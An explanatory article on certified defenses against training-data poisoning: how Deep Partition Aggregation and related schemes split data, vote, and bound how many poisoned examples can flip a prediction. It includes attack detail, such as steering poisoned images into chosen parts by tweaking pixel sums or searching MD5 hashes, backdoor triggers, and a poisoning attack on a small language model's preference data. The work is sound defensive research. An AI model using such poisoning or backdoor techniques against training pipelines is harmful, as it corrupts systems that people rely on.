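# How the choice of data partition shapes certified defenses against data poisoning

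## How splitting the data and voting yields a guarantee

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker inserts, removes or alters some of the training examples to make the model worse at everything, to change its answer on a few chosen inputs, or to plant a backdoor, which is a pattern that triggers the wrong answer on any input containing it. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. It also lists a few cases outside the laboratory, including two involving systems that kept learning from what the public sent them. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and took it down after less than 24 hours of contact with users. In the other case, attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt what Gmail's spam filter learned.

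Filters that drop out-of-place training examples stop many poisoning attacks, but attacks can be designed to evade them. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed such attacks and raised a spam classifier's test error from 3% to 24% with just 3% poisoned data. A filter is an empirical defense, supported only by the attacks it has survived, so a new attack may defeat it. A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change the prediction for one test input. It requires an assumption about how much data the attacker can add or change, but none about the attacker's strategy.

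In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020, published at ICLR 2021), Levine and Feizi gave what they believed to be the first such certificate against general poisoning, meaning the insertion or removal of any training examples. Earlier researchers had certified single predictions against changed labels, or had proved bounds on a classifier's average accuracy that hold only if the test data and the clean training data come from the same distribution. Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) doesn't need that assumption, and its proof is short and requires no background in the field.

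### The algorithm

The defender picks a number k, and a partition rule assigns each training example to exactly one of k parts. Levine and Feizi choose the part by hashing the example's own content. The defender then trains a separate model, called a base classifier, on each part alone. To classify a new input, the defender runs all k models on it and counts each prediction as one vote. The class with the most votes wins, even without a majority, and ties go to the class with the smaller index.

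Training has to be deterministic, so that the same set of examples always gives the same model. Neural network training normally is not, because the result depends on the order of the examples and on random numbers drawn during training. Levine and Feizi therefore sort each part before training and fix the random seed. They use the part's number as its seed because they found that models sharing one seed tended to make the same mistakes, which lowers the vote's accuracy somewhat.

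Voting ensembles long predate these defenses, but the classical versions train each model on a random sample of the data, often as much as half of it. That is good for accuracy but useless against poisoning, because one poisoned example would reach half of the models. Small random samples would be safer, and Levine and Feizi compared them with disjoint parts. With 60,000 training examples, 50 labels per model and 200 flipped labels, a random sample contains a flipped label 15.4% of the time, while with disjoint parts the flips reach at most 16.7% of the models. The disjoint split therefore gives up very little, and its certificate is exact with a finite number of models, whereas random sampling gives one that holds only with high probability.

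### The certificate and its proof

The size of an attack is the number of insertions and removals needed to turn the clean training set into the poisoned one (the size of their symmetric difference). Altering an example or flipping its label counts as two, because it amounts to removing the old version and inserting a new one.

Write $n_c$ for the number of votes that class $c$ receives on an input $x$, and let $c$ be the winner. The theorem gives the attack size that the prediction is certain to withstand:

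$$\bar\rho(x)=\left\lfloor \frac{n_c-\max_{c'\neq c}\left(n_{c'}+\mathbb{1}[c'<c]\right)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

This is half the vote margin (the winner's votes minus the runner-up's), rounded down. The extra term $\mathbb{1}[c'<c]$ equals one when the rival class has the smaller index and would therefore win a tie, and zero otherwise.

Suppose a poisoned training set differs from the original by at most $\bar\rho(x)$ insertions and removals. Each inserted or removed example belongs to only one part, so at most $\bar\rho(x)$ of the k parts have different contents. Training is deterministic, so a part with unchanged contents yields the same model, which casts the same vote. At most $\bar\rho(x)$ votes can therefore change. A changed vote reduces the margin most when it moves from the winner to its closest rival, which takes one vote from the first and adds one to the second. Each change therefore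 shrinks the margin by at most two, and all the changes together shrink it by at most $2\bar\rho(x)$. The formula for $\bar\rho(x)$ keeps this total small enough that the winner does not change.

Suppose that k is 50, and that 34 models label a photograph "cat", 14 label it "dog" and two pick something else. The margin is 20 votes. If ten votes moved from "cat" to "dog", the count would be tied at 24, and "cat" would win the tie if it came before "dog" in the list of classes. An eleventh moved vote would make "dog" win by 25 to 23, so the certificate covers 10 changes. If "dog" came first in the list, it would win the tie, and the certificate would cover only nine. The certificate counts insertions and removals, and altering an image counts as one of each, so a radius of 10 covers ten injected images but only five altered ones.

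The proof bounds the number of parts whose contents change, and the number of poisoned examples matters only because each one can change at most one part. The proof doesn't limit how much poison goes into a single part. A thousand poisoned examples in the same part can still change only one vote.

Although the theorem starts from the clean data, a defender can apply it without having seen that data. The theorem holds for any starting set, and the symmetric difference is the same in both directions, so the defender can count the votes of models trained on data that may already contain poison. A radius of 10 then means that the clean data would have produced the same prediction, provided the attacker made no more than 10 changes.

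The guarantee needs one more condition for backdoor attacks, because the attacker also modifies the test input. Wang and Feizi (2023) point out in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that the guarantee still applies, assuming the trigger pattern would not fool models trained on clean data.

A certified prediction can be wrong, since 34 of 50 models may agree on a mistake. The usual measure is therefore certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the ensemble both classifies correctly and certifies at a given attack size. Levine and Feizi compute it as if the attacker could choose a different poisoned training set for each test input. A real attacker must use one poisoned training set for all of them, and so can do no more damage than this calculation assumes. Levine and Feizi summarize each experiment by its median certified robustness, the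 attack size at which certified accuracy is 50%.

### Why more models do not simply mean more protection

A unanimous vote among k models has a margin of k, so no prediction can have a certificate above k/2. With 50 models, the limit is 25 changes. Adding models raises this limit, but each training example goes to just one model, so each model sees only 1/k of the data. Levine and Feizi tested DPA on the standard image datasets MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes) and GTSRB (39,209 German traffic signs in 43 classes). Their results are below, with the number of images per model calculated from the size of each dataset.

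| Data set | k | Images per model | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certified robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | about 784 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | about 392 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
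| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |

Later work started from the CIFAR-10 results. Going from 50 models to 250 raises the maximum number of certified changes from 25 to 125 but lowers the median from nine to five. To certify nine changes, the winning class needs a lead of at least 18 votes, or 36% of 50. Five changes require a lead of only ten votes, or 4% of 250, yet on half of the test images the lead is no larger than that. With 250 models, each one trains on only 20 images per class, so the models are often wrong and their votes scatter. With 1,000 models, the vote is right on fewer than half of the images even without an attack, so there is no median to report. Using more models still has an advantage that the median does not show, since 50 models cannot certify more than 25 changes on any image.

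The size of the guarantee depends heavily on the task. On MNIST, a model trained on 20 images is right about half the time, and a vote among 3,000 such models is right 93% of the time. The median certificate covers 509 insertions or removals, a little under 1% of the training set. On CIFAR-10, it covers nine, in a training set of 50,000.

Wang and Feizi later applied DPA to a reduced-resolution version of ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, using between 3 and 16 models. Sixteen models can certify at most eight changes, a tiny number for a data set of this size. Wang and Feizi narrowed the layers of each network by a factor of the square root of k, the number of models. Training all 16 then took 2.9 hours in total, compared with 5.3 for a single large model, although classifying the validation images took several times longer. As a rule of thumb, they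 propose setting k to the size of the data set divided by the number of examples a model needs to learn the task.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) gives a theoretical reason to think that this ratio is the real limit. It proposes an upper bound on the robustness of any defense. If the conjecture is true, DPA comes within a constant factor of the bound, as long as its base classifiers use the most data-efficient learning method. Better voting schemes would then bring only modest gains, and larger ones would have to come from models that need fewer examples.

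### The black-box assumption

The proof treats every base classifier as a black box, using no information about how it reacts to poison. It therefore has to assume that a single poisoned example in a part with 1,000 examples flips the model's vote to the class that helps the attacker most. This may be nearly true for a model trained on 50 images, but it is probably far too pessimistic for one trained on 1,000.

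In one special case, it is now possible to measure how much the black-box count understates an ensemble's robustness. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many flipped labels it would take to move each base classifier's vote to each other class, then find the fewest flips that would overturn the whole vote. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, ten models certified a median of 219 label flips, while 1,000 models certified 173. Under the black-box count, ten models could never certify more than five. The result weakens the conclusion many drew from the 2021 numbers, that strong guarantees require very large k, but only in a narrow setting. The attacker may change only labels, and the base classifiers in that experiment are idealized networks of infinite width with strong regularization,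 which makes each of them hard to flip. The advantage over the black-box count disappears as k grows.

Tests with real attacks also suggest that the voting ensemble withstands more poisoning than its certificate guarantees. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) reports an attack that poisoned 10% of the preference data used to tune a small language model, OLMo-1B. Depending on the target and the sampling temperature, the attack succeeded between 9% and 47% of the time against a single model and less than 3% of the time against an ensemble of 20. Poison on that scale very likely reaches all 20 parts of the data, so no certificate covers it. This evidence is again empirical and comes from one attack, and the warning about filters applies to it as well.

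### What the vote counts

Little in the proof is specific to images, or to inserting and removing examples. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restates the theorem for any kind of data. The prediction is safe as long as the size of the attack multiplied by the spread does not exceed the same bound as before, which is half the vote margin, with the tie correction, rounded down. The size of the attack is measured in whatever unit suits the data, and the spread is the largest number of partitions that one changed item can affect.

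In DPA the spread is one, because each example sits in a single part. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) describes a scheme that uses every example to train several base classifiers and obtains better guarantees than DPA despite the larger spread.

The partition rule determines the unit in which the guarantee is measured. With a content hash, a lead of 20 votes corresponds to ten inserted or removed examples. If the rule assigns the connections of a network to different models, the same lead corresponds to ten added or deleted connections. If it assigns data by collection date, the lead corresponds to a stretch of time during which the attacker may poison any amount of data. The usefulness of a rule therefore depends on which changes it confines to a few votes, and whether those are the changes an attacker could make.

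## What a partition rule is allowed to depend on

DPA's proof requires that one inserted example change only one part, so every other example must stay where it was. A rule that depends on the whole data set can break the proof, because one new example may move many old ones to different parts.

Levine and Feizi require only that their hash function's value depend on nothing but the example it assigns. Changing the other examples, their number or their order then has no effect on where a given example goes. Any deterministic function with this property works. The certificate holds even if the attacker knows the function and chooses which part each poisoned example goes to, because it already assumes that the poison lands where it does the most harm.

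A partition rule may also use trusted data, the part of the training data that the attacker cannot change under the threat model. Trusted data is the same before and after the attack, so it cannot cause an item to switch parts. The rule must not depend on other items that the attacker could change.

### The general theorem

Gosch and colleagues state this condition for data of any kind. They divide a data set $D$ into a collection $\mathcal{T}$ of trusted objects and a collection $\mathcal{O}$ of objects that an attacker may change. The partition rule $h$ takes all of $\mathcal{T}$ and a single object $o$ from $\mathcal{O}$, and returns a whole number. The remainder after dividing that number by k determines the part:

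$$P_i=\left(\mathcal{T},\ \{\,o\in\mathcal{O} : h(\mathcal{T},o)\equiv i \pmod k\,\}\right)$$

Because $h$ is applied to each object separately, no object in $\mathcal{O}$ can affect which part another is assigned to. Each base classifier receives all of $\mathcal{T}$ and its own part of $\mathcal{O}$.

The distance $d(D,\tilde D)$ is the size of the attack that turns $D$ into the poisoned set $\tilde D$, and $d_h$ is the spread. The prediction on an input $x$ stays the same whenever

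$$d_h\cdot d(D,\tilde D)\ \le\ \bar\rho(x)$$

The bound $\bar\rho(x)$ and its proof are the same as in DPA, except that up to $d_h\cdot d(D,\tilde D)$ models may now change. DPA is the special case in which $\mathcal{T}$ is empty, the objects are the training examples, the distance is the symmetric difference, and the spread is one.

The spread depends on both the rule and the distance. Suppose the attacker can only flip labels, and each flip counts as one change. If the rule hashes an image together with its label, a flip moves the example from one part to another, so the spread is two. If the rule hashes only the image, the example stays in its part and the spread is one, so the same lead certifies about twice as many flips. Here the labels are the objects in $\mathcal{O}$, and the images are trusted data.

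The theorem requires only that the value of one object in $\mathcal{O}$ has no effect on which part another object goes to. The objects don't have to be statistically independent. Gosch and colleagues work with graphs such as citation networks, where the items are connected and so aren't separate random draws. They assign an edge, for example, by hashing the features of the two nodes it connects, and their threat model treats those features as trusted.

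The theorem assumes that an attacker cannot alter the trusted data, but it provides no way to check this. Each trusted object influences every base classifier, so an attacker who alters one may change all k votes, and the certificate then no longer guarantees anything. The same is true of anything else the models share, such as a pretrained network they all start from.

### Two rules that break the proof

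Hashing usually produces parts of slightly different sizes. A defender could make them equal by sorting the examples and dealing them out in turn, but then a single inserted example can change every part. With six examples, a to f, and three parts, dealing gives {a, d}, {b, e} and {c, f}. If the attacker inserts an example y that sorts between c and d, then d, e and f each move down one place, and all three parts change, to {a, y, f}, {b, d} and {c, e}.

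A larger data set doesn't help, because every example after the insertion point moves to the next part. All k parts change as long as at least k − 1 examples sort after the new one. If a defender dealt CIFAR-10's 50,000 images into 250 parts this way, inserting one image near the middle of the order would leave each part with roughly the first half of its own images and the second half of a neighbouring part's. The spread of this rule is k, and the right-hand side of the theorem never exceeds k/2, so the theorem cannot certify any prediction against even one insertion.

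A single insertion would probably do little damage in practice. Each of the 250 models would still train on about 200 images, nearly all of them clean, and most would vote as before. But a reshuffle could easily overturn a lead of two or three votes, and an attacker who can simulate the training could try many insertions until one produced the wrong answer. A defender who overlooked the problem and applied DPA's formula would claim that a lead of 100 votes withstands 50 insertions, which the proof does not support.

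Clustering fails for a similar reason. A defender might group the data with k-means so that each model specialises in similar items. K-means assigns each point to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. With two clusters, the points 0, 2, 4, 10 and 12 form the groups {0, 2, 4} and {10, 12}, whose centres are 2 and 11.

Suppose the attacker adds the point 100. The algorithm first groups it with 10 and 12, which moves that group's centre from 11 to about 40.7. Now 10 and 12 are closer to the centre at 2, so they move to that group. The algorithm ends with {0, 2, 4, 10, 12} and {100}. One insertion has changed both parts, and the attacker's point is now the only training data for one of the models.

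If the defender had computed the centres 2 and 11 from trusted data and kept them fixed, the point 100 would have joined 10 and 12, and the other part would not have changed. Sorting the examples without their labels is also safe if the attacker can change only labels, because, as Mohgaonkar and colleagues note, no such attack changes the partition.

The table below applies the same check to other rules. The last column gives the largest number of parts that one inserted example can change.

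| Rule | What it depends on besides the example | Parts changed |
|---|---|---|
| Row number in the file, taken as a remainder after division by k | the number of rows above it | k |
| A random part for each example, drawn in reading order from one generator | the number of examples before it | k |
| Equal-sized blocks cut from the sorted list | the whole data set | k |
| Alphabetical ranges fixed in advance | nothing | 1 |
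| The nearest of k centres computed from trusted data | trusted data | 1 |

The condition also applies to anything the defender does to the data before splitting it. If a filter removes examples that lie too far from the average of the whole data set, one extreme poisoned example shifts that average and may change which clean examples the filter removes in many parts. To keep the certificate, the defender can run the filter separately inside each part or set its threshold from trusted data.

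### Leaks between parts during training

The proof requires deterministic training as well as a sound partition rule. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (2022) extends DPA to regression and requires only that each model's prediction be deterministic given its training set and the input.

The ensemble in that scheme returns the median of the models' predictions. Suppose nine of 11 models predict that a house will sell for less than a certain price, and two predict more. To push the median above that price, the attacker has to move at least four models across it, so the median stays below the price if the attacker changes only three. A nine-to-two vote between two classes also tolerates three changed models, since half of the seven-vote lead, rounded down, is three.

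"Deterministic" here must mean both that running the same program twice gives the same result and that each model depends only on its own part of the data and on trusted data. A reproducible program can fail the second condition if all the models use a quantity that depends on the whole dataset.

If the order of the examples comes from the file, an attacker who rearranges the file can change all k models without inserting or removing anything. Measured by the symmetric difference, this attack has size zero. Levine and Feizi prevent it by sorting each part before training. Sorting at this stage is harmless because an example's position depends only on other examples in the same part.

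Random numbers can leak information in a similar way. Training uses them, for example, to set the network's initial weights and to crop images. If a program trains the models one after another with a single random number generator, an extra example in the first part may use up extra random numbers and so change the ones every later model receives. Resetting the seed before training each model prevents this.

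The proof holds for any seeds that don't depend on data the attacker could change. When Levine and Feizi switched from a shared seed to separate ones, the accuracy of the vote rose from 95.33% to 95.85% on MNIST with 1,200 models, and from 54.98% to 55.90% on GTSRB with 100 models. They suggest that the shared seed may have given every model the same cropping pattern, and so the same bias.

Normalisation is easier to overlook. Before training a network, programmers usually rescale the inputs by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. If they compute these two constants on the whole training set, every image affects the inputs of every model. Levine and Feizi found that a published baseline they adapted for their experiments used constants from the full training set even when it trained on a small subset. They describe this as a minor error and corrected it by computing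 the constants separately for each subset.

The error probably had very little effect on accuracy, since one image among 50,000 barely moves an average. Under the black-box certificate, however, any change in a model's inputs counts as a changed vote, even one in the sixth decimal place. Because all k models share the constants, changing one image counts as changing all k votes. In data without a fixed range, such as incomes or sensor readings, a single extreme value could also shift the constants enough to do real damage.

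Decisions about when to stop training can leak in the same way. Gosch and colleagues found the training of their graph networks unstable, so they keep each network as it was in the training round with the lowest loss, a measure of its errors. They compute this loss within each part, training on half of the part's data and evaluating on the other half. If all the models had shared one validation set, a single poisoned item in it could have changed which version they kept of every network. Their method also has models generate additional labels for parts that contain very few, and it never uses the labels generated for one part in another.

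### When one item reaches several models

A defender may also give each example to several models. Copying every example into three parts makes the spread three, so a lead of 20 votes certifies only three changes, compared with ten in DPA. In return, each model trains on three times as much data as it would with disjoint parts.

A fair comparison keeps the amount of data per model constant. In DPA with 50 models, each model trains on 1/50 of the data. The same is true with 150 models and three copies of each example, so those models should be about as accurate. Suppose the winning class leads by 40% of the votes in both ensembles. With 50 models, the lead is 20 votes, which certifies ten changes. With 150 models, the lead is 60 votes, and 30 models would have to switch their votes to erase it. Each changed example can affect three models (a spread of three), so this lead also certifies ten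 changes. By this count, making copies triples the training work without improving the certificate.

Finite Aggregation, the overlapping scheme in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, gets stronger certificates from the duplicated data by tracking which models use which data. For a spread of $s$, the defender hashes the examples into $ks$ small parts and trains $ks$ models. A fixed rule assigns each part to $s$ models, so each model trains on $s$ parts, or about $1/k$ of the data, as in DPA with $k$ models.

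A poisoned example can affect only the $s$ models that use its small part, and the defender can check how those models vote. If a model votes for the winning class, the attacker can reduce the lead by two votes by switching it to the runner-up. Switching a model that votes for a third class reduces the lead by one vote, and a model that already votes for the runner-up can't be used to reduce it further. The defender adds up these losses for each small part and assumes an attack of size $r$ hits the $r$ parts with the largest losses. The total is never more than the general theorem allows for, and it is often less.

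Suppose six DPA models classify a photograph, and three vote "cat" while the others vote "dog", "deer" and "bird". One poisoned example can turn a "cat" vote into a "dog" vote, leaving a tie at two votes each. Finite Aggregation with a spread of two would use 12 models and send each small part of the training data to two neighbouring models. Assume the votes are in the same proportions, six for "cat" and two for each of the others. If no two neighbours both vote "cat", a poisoned example can take at most one vote from "cat" while adding two to "dog", so "cat" still wins five to four.

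The experimental gains were modest. On CIFAR-10 with k = 50, a spread of 32 increased certified accuracy from 46.44% to 50.31% at 10 changes, but only from 19.36% to 19.93% at 20. Accuracy without an attack was almost the same as DPA's, but the defender had to train 1,600 models instead of 50. With smaller spreads, a few results on traffic signs were slightly worse than DPA's.

The spread can also rise when an attacker may change two kinds of data. To certify against changes to both labels and edges, Gosch and colleagues divide the labels and the edges into the same number of parts and give each model one part of each. With fewer label parts than edge parts, each label would have to go to several models, which would raise the spread.

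Some rules can depend on other items the attacker could change and still give a certificate, because the proof requires only a limit on how many parts each change can affect. Suppose a defender with 50 models hashes the examples into ten groups, then sorts each group and deals its examples out among five models reserved for that group. An inserted example can reshuffle the five parts in its group, but it cannot affect the other 45. The spread is five, so a lead of 20 votes certifies two insertions. Dealing out the entire sorted list is the same scheme with one group, so its spread is k.

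## Hashing the content of each example

A hash function turns data of any size into a whole number, and identical data always gives the same number. Because that number depends only on the example, hashing meets the proof's requirements without any trusted data. The defender still has to choose the hash function and which fields of the example to hash.

### The functions in use

For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values. A four-pixel image with the values 12, 200, 37 and 90 has a sum of 339. With 50 parts, it goes to part 39, the remainder when 339 is divided by 50. They recommend a function whose values range over far more numbers than k, the number of parts, and leave roughly evenly spread remainders. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values between 0 and 255, so its sum can be anything up to 783,360. The sum depends heavily on how bright the picture is, but the remainder hardly does,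 because raising one value by a single step moves the image to the next part.

The traffic sign images in GTSRB range from 15×15 to 250×250 pixels, and Levine and Feizi resize them all to 48×48 for training. They hash the original images so that the certificate applies to the images as collected.

More recent work often uses MD5, a general-purpose function that turns any string of bits into a number between 0 and 2<sup>128</sup> − 1. Gosch and colleagues apply it to the features of a graph's nodes and note that any hash function would work. Cryptographers abandoned MD5 because they can construct two different inputs with the same hash value. This is harmless here because it only lets an attacker put two examples in the same part.

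Some graph defenses hash an item's index instead of its content. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) does this for nodes and edges, and *AGNNCert* (2025) describes an earlier method, GNNCert, that does the same. Hashing an index is safe only if the attacker cannot renumber the items. If inserting one node renumbered all the nodes after it, the rule would fail the same way a rule based on row numbers does.

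For their ImageNet experiments, Wang and Feizi replaced the plain sum with a weighted one:

$$h_W(X)=\sum_i W_iX_i \bmod p$$

Here $X_i$ are the pixel values, $p$ is the first prime above 2<sup>48</sup> (about 281 trillion), and each weight $W_i$ is a random number from 0 to $p-1$. Two different images get the same value with probability at most $1/p$, because they differ in at least one pixel and, whatever the other weights are, only one value of that pixel's weight makes the two sums equal. Wang and Feizi computed two such sums for each image, using separate weights. The probability that any two of the 1,281,167 images would match on both was at most about 10<sup>-17</sup>, and they found no match.

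They made the change partly because the plain sum had confused other researchers, who assumed that an attacker could easily direct poison at a chosen model by adjusting the pixel total. The weighted sum also makes sorting faster. DPA has to put examples in a fixed order before training. For $N$ images of $D$ values each, sorting by comparing pixels takes on the order of $DN\log N$ steps in the worst case, while sorting by hash value takes on the order of $N(\log N+D)$. Sorting by hash value works only if no two images have the same value, because images with equal values might stay in file order, which an attacker could change.

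### Which fields to hash

The hashed fields determine how many parts each kind of attack can change. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, give the count for a hash of the whole example. If an attacker makes $r_{ins}$ insertions, $r_{del}$ deletions and $r_{mod}$ modifications, the number of changed parts is at most

$$r_{ins}+r_{del}+2\,r_{mod}$$

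As in DPA's theorem, a modification counts twice, so a lead that withstands ten changed parts covers, for example, four insertions, two deletions and two modifications.

A defender can reduce the number of parts that some actions can change by leaving fields out of the hash. The table gives the largest number of parts that one action can change. The last column assumes that every item has an identifier, such as a serial number, that the attacker cannot alter on existing items.

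| Action | Hash of content and label | Hash of content only | Hash of identifier only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an example | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove an example | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Flip a label | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Edit the content | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Swap the labels of two examples | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Levine and Feizi's pixel sum ignores the label, so their implementation of DPA falls in the middle column. With their hash, a radius of 10 covers ten flipped labels, although the theorem as stated guarantees only five.

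It makes sense to leave out of the hash whatever the attacker can change most easily. If a company photographs products itself and pays strangers to label the pictures, it should hash only the pictures. If it has reliable serial numbers but stores the image files where others can overwrite them, it should hash only the serial numbers.

The remaining fields must still take many different values. A hash of the label alone would send every CIFAR-10 image of the same class to the same part, so at most ten of the k models would receive any data. The ensemble would be useless, although its certificate would still be valid.

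### Duplicates and near-duplicates

A content hash sends identical examples to the same part, so copies of one poisoned image can together change only one vote. Formally, Levine and Feizi treat the training data as a set, in which an identical labelled example can occur only once, while *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* treats it as a multiset, in which each copy counts.

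Defenders often delete repeated examples before training. This is safe with a content hash, which puts all copies of an example in the same part, so deleting repeats within each part has the same effect as deleting them across the whole data set. A hash of identifiers may put copies in different parts. If the program then keeps only one copy, an attacker could insert a copy that replaces the original. That single insertion would change two parts, removing an example from one and adding one to the other.

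The same image may also appear several times with different labels. Levine and Feizi discuss this case for their version of DPA that defends only against flipped labels. This version ignores labels when it assigns images to models, so all the copies go to one model, and any number of label changes to that image counts as a single flip. None of the data sets in their experiments contained such repeats.

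Near-duplicates can land in different parts, because a hash generally ignores similarity. Brightening one pixel by one step moves an image to the next part under the pixel sum, and to an unpredictable part under MD5. Mirroring the image leaves the pixel sum unchanged, so under that hash the mirrored copy stays in the same part. An attacker can still reach 100 parts by making 100 slightly different versions of one poisoned image. The certificate remains correct because these count as 100 insertions.

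But an attacker may find it easy to insert 100 images. Someone who films a traffic sign can contribute dozens of nearly identical frames, and a website can publish many crops of one photograph. A certificate against ten inserted images gives little protection against a single contributor who supplies 100.

Removing near-duplicates before hashing would break the proof, as filtering the whole data set does, because one inserted image could cause similar clean images to be deleted from several parts. Removing near-duplicates separately within each part avoids this, but misses similar images that the hash has put in different parts.

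### Uneven parts

If a hash is equally likely to send each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images to any of 1,000 parts, the average part has 50 images, with a standard deviation of about seven. Roughly 95% of the parts would have between 36 and 64 images. The smallest would have about 30 and the largest a little over 70. The standard deviation is close to the square root of the average, so the variation matters most when the parts are small. The standard deviation is about 22% of the average when parts average 20 examples, and about 3% when they average 1,000.

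Uneven parts lower accuracy because each extra example helps less as a part grows. Suppose a model is wrong on 60% of test images after training on 40 examples, on 52% after 50, and on 48% after 60. Two models trained on 50 examples each have an average error of 52%. If one has 40 and the other 60, the average is 54%, because removing 10 examples raises the error more than adding 10 lowers it. Levine and Feizi make this argument in general form. Error is usually a convex function of the number of training examples, so by Jensen's inequality the average error over varying sizes is at least the error at the average size.

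The size of the loss depends on how the curve bends. If the error falls in proportion to $n^{-b}$, where $n$ is the number of examples, and the average part has $m$ examples, a standard approximation gives

$$\text{relative increase in error}\approx\frac{b(b+1)}{2m}$$

For $b=0.5$ and $m=50$, this is 0.75%, so an error of 50% would rise to about 50.4%. The increase would be larger for a steeper curve. Levine and Feizi compared hashing with sorting in their label-flipping defense and found that the average accuracy of the base classifiers ranged from about equal to 2.6 points lower with hashing.

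Finite Aggregation assigns the same number of small parts to every model. This balance doesn't invalidate the proof, because the rule assigns part numbers, which are fixed in advance, rather than examples. Models still receive different amounts of data because the parts vary in size, and the variation is about the same as in DPA.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* proposes an upper bound, for each test input, on how much poisoning any learning method can tolerate. Let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which some method predicts the most likely label with at least a fixed probability. Consider an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data and can insert or remove training examples. According to the conjecture, this attacker can reduce any method trained on N examples to a random guess on that input by changing, on average, at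 most a constant times N/n examples. Roughly, if N/n examples are poisoned, a random sample of n examples contains about one of them.

The paper proves this for three idealised problems. In the easiest one, the learner can tell which inputs belong together and only has to learn each group's name. With 100 classes, it needs on the order of 100 labelled examples to learn the name of a given group. The attacker swaps two class names throughout the training data. In a training set of 50,000, this relabels about 1,000 examples, or 2%, and the result looks exactly like clean data in which the two names were reversed. A method that learns the names from the data will therefore learn the swapped names.

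In the hardest problem, no input carries information about another, so the learner can only memorise. In the third, the examples of each class are normally distributed around an unknown centre. In all three, the tolerable amount of poison is inversely proportional to the number of examples needed. The photographs in CIFAR-10 fit none of these problems, so the limit for that dataset is still a conjecture.

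DPA's claim to be nearly optimal rests on this limit. Each base classifier trains on about $n=N/k$ examples. The argument treats a class's share of the votes as the probability that a model trained on $n$ random clean examples would choose that class. If $p_1$ is this probability for the winner and $p_2$ for the runner-up, the certificate covers approximately

$$\frac{N}{2n}\,(p_1-p_2)$$

changes. For CIFAR-10 with 50 models, $n$ is 1,000, and a lead of 36 percentage points gives nine changes. As long as the lead stays above some constant, the certificate grows in proportion to N/n, as the conjectured limit does.

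The vote share can be treated as a probability only if the hash distributes the examples uniformly. If some parts are much smaller than others, their models learn from fewer than n examples. A hash that separates the data by kind is worse, because if it uses only the label, for example, each model sees only one or a few classes and its vote does not reflect what a model would learn from n random examples. In both cases the certificate would still be valid, but the argument that it is near the best possible would fail.

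The claim also allows for a constant factor, so a defense that certified five times as many changes as DPA on every image would not contradict it.

The paper also tested how much DPA gains from base classifiers that need less data, using existing recipes for data augmentation (altering training images). With augmentation, a base classifier needed about half as much data to reach similar accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a quarter to a third as much on GTSRB. DPA could therefore use more models without making each one less accurate. At similar certified accuracy, the number of changes it could withstand roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on GTSRB.

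In an earlier result, defenses based on nearest neighbours, which classify an input by the labels of the most similar training examples, tolerated much more poison than DPA when low accuracy was acceptable. The paper then used a nearest-neighbour classifier with the same image features as the base classifier in DPA. This ensemble was similarly robust, which suggests that the advantage came from the learner and not from the way the defense handled poison.

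### Attackers who know the hash

Anyone who knows the hash function can choose where a poisoned example goes. With the pixel sum and 250 parts, no part is more than 125 steps away, so changing at most 125 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values by one step each is always enough, and nobody would see the difference. MD5 is also easy to get around, because an attacker can keep adding faint random noise to an image and computing its hash until it lands in the chosen part, which takes about 250 attempts on average. This method also works against Wang and Feizi's weighted sum if the attacker knows the weights.

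An attacker who knows the hash does best by putting each poisoned example in a different part whose model votes for the current winner. DPA's certificate already accounts for that attack, so knowing the hash doesn't weaken the guarantee.

Keeping the hash secret, for example by mixing in a random key, helps only on average. If 100 poisoned examples land at random in 250 parts, some share a part, and on average they reach 82 or 83 parts instead of 100.

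The attacker also wastes some examples on models that do not vote for the winner. Suppose 120 of 250 models vote "cat", 60 vote "dog" and 70 vote for other classes, and "cat" wins ties. The certificate covers 30 changes. An attacker who knows the hash might succeed with 31 examples, each placed with a "cat" model. Without the key, the attacker affects models at random, and each affected model reduces the lead of "cat" by an average of 1.24 votes, even if every affected model switches to "dog". The attacker would then need about 55 examples for an even chance of success. The certificate remains at 30, because 31 examples might all land on "cat" models by luck.

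The defender can choose the key after collecting the data, so that no attacker could have known it when creating the poison. But the choice must not depend on the data. If the defender tried many keys and kept the one that gave the most even parts, inserting one example could change which key is kept and so change all k parts.

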